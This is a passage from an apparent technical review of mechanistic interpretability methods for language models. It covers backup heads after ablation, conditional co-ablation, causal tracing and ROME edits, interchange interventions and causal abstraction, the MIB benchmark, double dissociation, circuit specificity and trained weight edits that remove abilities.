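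Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 circuit, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the steepest among the backups was −0.13.

A negative slope does not by itself show opposition, because a head that already helps a little, and helps more as the name movers' signal weakens, also has one. The GPT-2 backups seem to behave this way. In a separate experiment, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The evidence is therefore stronger for a response that exists before the ablation than for pre-existing opposition in every case. It also comes only from true-or-false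 verdicts, read at a single token, and from one small circuit. It is unknown whether the law holds when a model writes out several steps of reasoning.

Other work confirms that components often oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain its backup heads.

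Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different kinds of compensation on the same name-completion task. After they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, greater net contributions from other components supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied the rest.

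The amount of compensation also depended on the model. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from Pythia-410M, the rest of the model made up the entire loss. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered. A small drop in a small model is therefore poor evidence that the drop would also be small in a larger one.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup does almost nothing in the intact model, a researcher has to damage the model to find it. Gong and colleagues proposed a systematic way to do this in July 2026, which they call *conditional co-ablation*:

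1. Choose a primary set S, the components already known to do the job.
2. Remove each other component u by itself and measure how much the model's output changes.
3. Restore everything, remove all of S together, and record the output as a new reference point.
4. With S still missing, remove each u in turn and measure the change from the new reference.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the components by the result.

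In the example that opened this section, the backup head scores 3 − 0 = 3. An irrelevant head scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a head that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results when components are measured individually in the intact model. Their actual measure of change is a squared distance between outputs that gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability.

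One test of the new method used the GPT-2 circuit, with the three name movers as S. The task was to pick out the eight known backups from the 141 remaining heads. The new method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best standard method that used only the intact model. When S was a set of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the new method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so it was detecting backups for the name movers in particular.

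Removing the groups separately and together shows how much single ablations miss. The intact model's logit difference in this experiment was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even with all eleven heads gone, about half of the logit difference remained, so other components must also support the right answer.

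The method is less precise than the headline figure suggests. Its top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. Still, adding those top eight to a circuit without backups reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Gong and colleagues also tested whether the ranking predicts which heads perform the repair in other mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The researcher also has to supply the primary set, which is often uncertain in studies of reasoning.

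### Claims that a component is irrelevant

A small drop after a single ablation shows that the model performs nearly as well without that component while everything else is in place. The component may still have been contributing, and removing it together with its backups might cause a much larger drop. Philosophers discuss the same problem using cases such as two assassins who each fire a fatal shot, where the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies this analysis to neural networks and concludes that methods which remove one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

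The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and in 85.5 per cent of those cases no single head's removal would have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

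Testing every combination of components is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples, and current models are far larger. The strength of a claim that a component is irrelevant therefore depends on how many and which combinations the researcher tested. At a minimum, the researcher should remove the components already known to do the job, then test whether also removing the one in question has a further effect.

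### Claims that reasoning sits in one place

Redundancy also weakens claims about where in a model an ability is located. Suppose a researcher finds the head that works out who is in front of whom in a queue, and shows that it has a large direct effect. If other heads can take over, the intact model still uses this head to work out the order on those prompts, but removing it would not remove the ability, and a circuit containing only that head would be incomplete.

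Some evidence suggests that components overlap in this way in reasoning too. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified heads for three components of step-by-step deduction. Removing some of these heads lowered performance more than removing random heads did, and removing the heads for all three components together brought it close to zero in every model. Removing all three also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test more than removing one did. The proposed explanation is that heads that read information from the prompt can stand in for one another, but the experiment did not test this directly.

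A location claim is easier to defend if it separates what a component does in the intact model from what the model can do without it. Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that the three name mover heads do most of the copying in ordinary runs, but not that GPT-2 needs them to complete the sentence. For reasoning, the researcher should also test the damaged model on unfamiliar problems. The mixed behaviour of GPT-2's eight backups suggests that a backup may follow a cruder procedure that gives the same answers on familiar prompts.

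## Sufficiency: restoring components and matching them to an algorithm

Ablation disrupts a component in a run that gives the right answer. To test sufficiency, a researcher instead starts with a run that gives the wrong answer, copies in one component's activation from a run that gave the right one, and measures how far the output shifts toward the right answer. This is activation patching used to restore information rather than remove it.

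Ablating a component and restoring it can give opposite results. If either of two heads can produce an answer alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one to a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, removing either breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. Restoring components one at a time can therefore find duplicates that single ablations miss, but it misses components that work only together. It also misses backups that become active only when another component fails, because the restored activation comes from an intact run in which the backup did nothing.

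### Testing a circuit in isolation

Restoring one component leaves the rest of the model running. A stricter test keeps only a proposed circuit and ablates everything else. The usual score is *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure such as the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.2. Then

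f = (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80 per cent of what ablating everything destroyed.

The same circuit can get a different faithfulness score if the researcher ablates the rest of the model differently. Suppose the figures above come from mean ablation, and the researcher switches to activations from a partner prompt with the opposite answer. With every component replaced, the model gives the partner's answer, and its logit difference is −5. The activations outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong answer, so the circuit's logit difference falls from 4.2 to, say, 1. Faithfulness is then (1 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

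The replacement also determines which task the circuit has to do. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a name-completion prompt paired with a version in which a random name replaces one of the originals. The circuit then has to choose the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

*Causal tracing* is a well-known use of restoration. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where a model recalls facts. The method compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

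1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher stores all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one hidden state to its clean value. A hidden state here is the residual stream at one token after one layer. Later layers then run as usual.

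The *indirect effect* of a hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

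To test whether the MLP blocks identified by causal tracing store facts, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" changed the model's weights. Its method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters one matrix in one MLP block so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone. This seemed to confirm that the traced blocks stored the facts.

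### Why a successful edit does not confirm a location

If that were right, an edit should work best where tracing locates the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. They traced each fact separately and edited it at several layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

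This may be partly because there was little variation for tracing to predict, since ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer but the last. But the finding also held for other editing methods and measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, including erasing a fact, or making the model recall one despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

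Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds where a run carries information, and an edit at another layer may override that information. Their results therefore undermine the argument that successful edits confirm the location Meng and colleagues proposed, though they do not refute the location itself. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which editing guided by tracing rivals fine-tuning. To credit tracing for that result, one would also need to know how well the same edits work elsewhere in the model.

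Knowing where a skill is located is also different from knowing how to train it. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, on several subjects and copied activations from the fine-tuned version into the original on the same prompts. On general-knowledge and biomedical questions, copying the activations of five components recovered more than 90 per cent of the gain that fine-tuning had produced in the likelihood of the correct answers. But when Asiaee trained small add-on modules, their performance depended on more than their placement.

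Asiaee also shows why researchers should restore a set of components together before calling it sufficient. Suppose one component affects the answer only through a second, and restoring either one raises the score by 4. Adding the separate results gives 8, but restoring both raises the score by only 4. Yan and colleagues found that the joint effect of two components in GPT-2 small was larger than the sum of their separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others.

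### Dormant pathways

A whole component may carry many kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions within one. If h is the activation on the base prompt, h\* is the activation on the source prompt and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (h\* · v − h · v)v

Researchers can find the direction v with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that has this effect even though the intact model does not seem to use it.

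Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

A base input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives h\* = (5, 0, 5). The first unit's value differs by 4 between the two inputs. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally, splits this difference evenly between them and gives h′ = (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, even though the third unit, which alone determines the output in normal runs, still has its base value of 1.

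Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They searched the layer 8 MLP block for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Earlier analysis had found no significant role for this block in the circuit.

Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the block's entire activation, which includes that direction, increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's average preference. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent.

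Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. This equivalence may explain the editing results, because an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had helped develop distributed alignment search. They applied the removal check to the third unit of the copying network, which plainly carries the number. Patching along that unit gives the expected output of 5. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with (0, −1, 2), a direction that the output weights cancel to zero. After this overlap is removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so the check would reject the correct direction.

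Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. They regard this as a null result, since their own studies have reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component, because three such components together would flip the answer.

The reply shows that the removal check is unreliable on its own, but it explains less well why a single direction had a large effect when the whole block did not. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block might contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Even then, the block as a whole would not pass the information on in normal runs. Patching along a direction can show that the direction can change the answer. Patching the whole component takes little compute and is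 a useful first check on whether the intact model relies on that component.

### Matching a model to an algorithm

Even a perfectly faithful circuit doesn't show what its components compute. *Causal abstraction* addresses this by comparing the model with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the model if each of its variables corresponds to part of the model's activations and intervening on a variable has the same effect on the output as intervening on the matching activations.

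The standard test is an *interchange intervention*, which gives a variable the value that it would have on a different input. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it computes (a + b) + c, with the sum a + b held in some middle layer. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, 1, 2, 3, and a source input, 4, 5, 6. The normal answers are 6 and 15.
2. In the algorithm, replace the base's value of a + b, which is 3, with the source's, which is 9. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
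3. Run the model on the source and store the activations that are supposed to hold a + b.
4. Run the model on the base and overwrite the same activations with the stored ones.
5. Check whether the model outputs 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, and it is informative because 12 is not the answer to either problem. An output of 6 would suggest that the model does not use the value of a + b at that location, or that it has another copy elsewhere. An output of 15 would suggest that the location holds the complete sum or all three numbers. A mismatch does not refute the algorithm, since the researcher may have tested the wrong location.

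A single match is also weak evidence that the location holds a + b, because the swap would also give 12 if the location held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2). With a source of 4, 7, 9, the swap would give 14 if the location held a + b, 17 if it held b + c, and 15 if it held a + c.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm correctly predicts the model's output under all the interventions tested, though other algorithms might do so too. This kind of test still bears more directly on the procedure claim than faithfulness does, because the researcher has to state the procedure in advance.

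### What a flexible map can match

An algorithm's variable may not have dedicated neurons, so the researcher also needs a map between activations and variables. Distributed alignment search learns a linear map. It rotates the activations so that the variable occupies a few of the new coordinates, replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates back.

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

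- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's activations differ for different inputs, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore calculate the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can provide an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

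In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found matches between algorithms and networks even when the networks could not do the task. For the name-completion task, they used an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names recur. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights. An untrained model cannot complete these sentences, so the map must have supplied the procedure. But in a small network that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50 per cent, apparently because the map was not flexible enough.

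One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. The restriction is reasonable but not a complete safeguard, because Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also contribute part of the answer.

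Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. A researcher who matches a model to an ordering algorithm using queues of people should therefore keep the map fixed and test it on parcels as well. Running the same search on an untrained model would also help, since a similar score there would show that the score comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

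### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding an algorithm's variables. Its tasks include name completion, one- and two-digit arithmetic, and multiple-choice science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, the top 0.2 per cent and so on, and measures faithfulness at each size. The *circuit–model distance* is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is the best score.

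Testing every connection separately takes too many runs in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates the results by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with that activation. A refined version averages gradients from several points between the original prompt and its partner. The table gives the circuit–model distance for some of these methods.

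| Method | Name completion, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Easier science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Refined version, partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Refined version, whole components instead of connections | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

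The refined version with partner prompts was generally the best method. But partner prompts had an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the benchmark also uses them to ablate everything outside the circuit when scoring. The ranking could therefore change under another ablation. Ranking whole components did poorly because keeping one component means keeping all its outgoing connections.

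Surprisingly, patching each connection exactly sometimes did worse than estimating its effect. On name completion, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small (lower is better) but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where the refined estimate scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on several together.

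In the variable track, distributed alignment search did best overall. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a large set of learned features, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

The arithmetic results are the most relevant to reasoning. The proposed algorithm is the school method of adding the units and carrying a 1 if necessary. Replacing the carry in the base 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry from the source 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the output from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2-2B, the methods performed no better than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best result from any layer was 66 per cent, although the model answers 95 per cent of the additions correctly. Llama may not use the carrying procedure, or it may represent the carry in a form that these methods cannot find.

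Later entries improved some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two successful approaches. One team averaged several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed direction between samples of the data. Neither was clearly best, because the ranking depended on the score. A second score in the benchmark rewards circuits for performing well, even if they outperform the full model. On this score, the refined version of attribution patching reached 3.20 for name completion in Gemma-2, where matching the full model at every size would give about 1. Its circuits therefore favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

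Adding a non-linear step to distributed alignment search raised average accuracy in Llama from 75 to 84 per cent when the variable was a city's continent. It did not help when the variable was the carry, with accuracy at 53 per cent compared with 54 for the linear method. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues and warn that researchers need more controls to show that such gains come from the model and not from the non-linear map.

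Papers from 2026 still use MIB but also identify gaps in it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests another attribution method on the circuit track, but notes that MIB works with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, while the paper mainly studies circuits of individual neurons. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone can correctly explain what those components do. It introduces a benchmark that asks AI agents to explain how a circuit's components work together. The benchmark builds on InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain known circuits, so each explanation can be checked against a correct answer.

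## Specificity: whether a component serves one ability or many

Suppose a researcher removes an MLP block from a model's first layer, and the model can no longer solve problems about the order of people in a queue. The block is necessary for these problems, but it may be equally necessary for spelling, translation and recalling capital cities, because every later layer works on what the first layer passes on. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, compares such a component to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line is not part of any manufacturing process. Many abilities depend on this kind of component, called a *bottleneck*, but it does not carry out any one of them in particular.

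A matched random control does not rule out the possibility that the ablated component is a bottleneck that many abilities depend on, because most randomly chosen components are not bottlenecks. The researcher therefore also has to test other abilities.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have the same problem. If damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, they call the result a *single dissociation*. This result doesn't by itself show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

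Chater and Ganis (1991) explain why this does not follow. Many people who can walk normally can hardly run, even though both use the same parts of the body, because running demands more of them. Similarly, a brain system working at half capacity might be adequate for an easy task but not for a hard one. The psychologist Tim Shallice discussed this problem, the *resource artefact*, in his 1988 book on dissociations.

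Mathematical word problems seem to be a hard task in this sense. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed groups of components from two models that combine attention with another way of processing sequences. Scores on GSM8K, a test made up of such problems, fell to zero under nearly every ablation. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, mostly fell by less than 6 per cent. A researcher who used only these two tests could wrongly conclude that nearly every group of components is specific to mathematical reasoning.

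A *double dissociation* is stronger evidence. It requires two lesions, or sites of damage, where one impairs ability X but not Y and the other impairs Y but not X. In the standard example, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single resource can explain a double dissociation, provided that having more of the resource never lowers either score. Suppose that a model's addition and grammar scores both depend only on how much of one resource it has left. If lesion A leaves the model worse at addition than lesion B does, A must have left less of the resource. But if B leaves the model worse at grammar than A does, B must have left less, which contradicts the first conclusion.

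Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists two other reasons that evidence from patients can mislead. Patients differed before the damage, and their brains may reorganise after it. Experiments on models largely avoid both problems, since a researcher can damage the same model twice and its weights do not change in between. But backup components can still respond to the damage, and differences in the resources that tasks need are still a problem. A double dissociation also does not prove that there are two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites earlier work in which distributed networks without separable parts produced double dissociations.

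Models may not reproduce the dissociations found in people. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Across 13 pairs of lesions, the two types shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance.

### A grid of circuits and tasks

*The Neuroscience Lens* recommends extending double dissociation to a grid with a row for each ablated circuit and a column for each task. This invented grid shows drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

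| Circuit removed | Addition | Grammar | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 50 | 3 | 35 |
| Grammar circuit | 4 | 45 | 30 |
| Ordering circuit | 46 | 44 | 48 |

The addition and grammar circuits doubly dissociate, meaning that removing either one impairs its own task but largely spares the other's. Removing the ordering circuit impairs all three tasks. Ordering performance also drops sharply whichever circuit is removed, so ordering may be a fragile task, or it may need what the other circuits provide. A researcher who reported only the diagonal, which gives each circuit's effect on its own task, would have three similar drops and no reason to treat the circuits differently.

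Ablation results can be hard to match to the names of abilities. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) compared ten abilities with ten benchmarks. For each ability, they zeroed the roughly 1 per cent of a model's MLP weights that mattered most for questions testing that ability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3 to 74.2 per cent. Removing those for contextual recall, which means repeating details from a passage without drawing inferences, lowered it to 73.5 per cent. Human experts matched the questions testing each ability to the intended ability 92.2 per cent of the time, so mislabelled questions are unlikely to be the main explanation for this result.

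Some circuits can be much more specific than others in the same model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing components for facts about countries usually left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100 per cent. Removing components for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62 to 73 per cent.

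### Circuits that recur across examples and tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

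They ranked components by two methods. One was the refined version of attribution patching that did well in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The other, relevance patching, uses a modified gradient that is meant to approximate real patching more closely. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of components. A task's circuit S consisted of the components that they had kept in at least half of the examples. If Cᵢ is the set for example i, then

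reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Reuse is high if the model depends on the same components across examples. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani zeroed each circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task. The *specificity gap* for a task is the drop from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. In the invented grid, the gap for addition is 50 − (4 + 46)/2 = 25 points. All these drops come from the same column, so fragility alone does not give a task a large gap.

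They did all this twice, treating either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or individual MLP neurons as the components.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

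The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific. For most tasks, removing a circuit did clearly more damage than removing random components of the same types, so these circuits would have passed a test of necessity alone. Neuron circuits were specific, but they contained only a small part of what the model used on any one example. Name completion was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not affect accuracy.

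MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits found by attribution patching. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Zeroing many whole blocks at once can also bring every task close to chance, and the gap will then be near zero even if some of the blocks do specialised work. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions for heads and blocks, but it has the same problem if it removes as many blocks.

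Addition was more separable than the other tasks. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that were not in the comparison task's circuit, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

The circuit found for a task depended heavily on the method used to find it. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, circuits of heads and blocks from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that attribution patching found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Anyone making a claim about "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to name the method that found it. The study included no problems that require several written steps, so its results may not carry over to longer reasoning.

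### Grammar and reasoning circuits

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, asked whether models separate two kinds of competence. *Formal* competence is getting the language right, for example making verbs agree with their subjects. *Functional* competence is using language for tasks such as reasoning, recalling facts or keeping track of objects. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

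The circuits had little in common. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". But excluding the connections that all the circuits shared lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

They also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's performance on one task another task's circuit can reproduce. On this measure, circuits did transfer better within each kind of competence than between the two. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit for one kind of task was tested on the other kind. Even within each group the figures are low, so they give little support to the idea that one circuit serves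 all functional tasks.

### Theory of mind

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same components for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

To find the relevant components, the researchers compared activations on two kinds of story that both involve outdated information, only one of which involves a belief. In a belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look. In a control story, a bus company changes its timetable, and the model has to say when the old printed schedule shows the bus leaving.

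The researchers selected up to 1 per cent of the units (individual numbers in the layers' outputs), choosing those whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story. They zeroed these units in 20 models. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activations differed least. The table gives the results across all models and eight ways of selecting the units. Larger estimates mean a larger drop or a larger difference between drops, and the brackets contain 95 per cent credible intervals.

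| Prediction about removing the selected units | Estimate | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| Lowers them more than the control does | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Lowers pragmatic scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| Lowers them more than the control does | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| Does not lower general language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
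| Lowers pragmatic scores more than language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The last prediction, which tests specificity most directly, failed. The result for general language is also only weak evidence that removing the selected units had no effect there, because the interval includes drops as large as those on theory of mind. Removing the selected units did only slightly more damage than removing the controls. The estimates suggest that removing the least responsive units did about three-quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones. The difference between the selected units and the controls held for only three of the eight selection methods.

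Tsvilodub and colleagues regard the results as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share components. They also found that, in the models they checked, removing the selected units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. The shared components may keep track of objects and their locations, whether or not a story involves anyone's beliefs.

### Removing an ability with a trained edit

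If an ability is spread over many components that also serve other abilities, removing whole components will always do unrelated damage. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train a small change to the weights instead. For a weight matrix W₀ with input x, the new output is

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Training adjusts the small matrices A and B, while W₀ and the constant α stay fixed. The rank r is 2, so the change to each matrix can respond to only two input directions and write to only two output directions. This form of edit, called LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune models with limited computing resources.

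Training tries to make the model indifferent between a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect one y⁻ by shrinking

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where x is now the prompt. At the same time, it penalises any effect the edit has on ordinary text, and it penalises large or widespread changes to the weights.

After SCALPEL's edits, Llama-3.2-1B preferred the correct answer less often, by 43 percentage points on name completion and by 20 to 28 points on translation, common sense, moral reasoning and analogies. Its average score across 24 tasks was 0.50 before the edits and between 0.47 and 0.50 afterwards. Methods that select important components and add noise to them did more unrelated damage. One such intervention on name completion raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 11.1 to 210, compared with 11.2 after SCALPEL.

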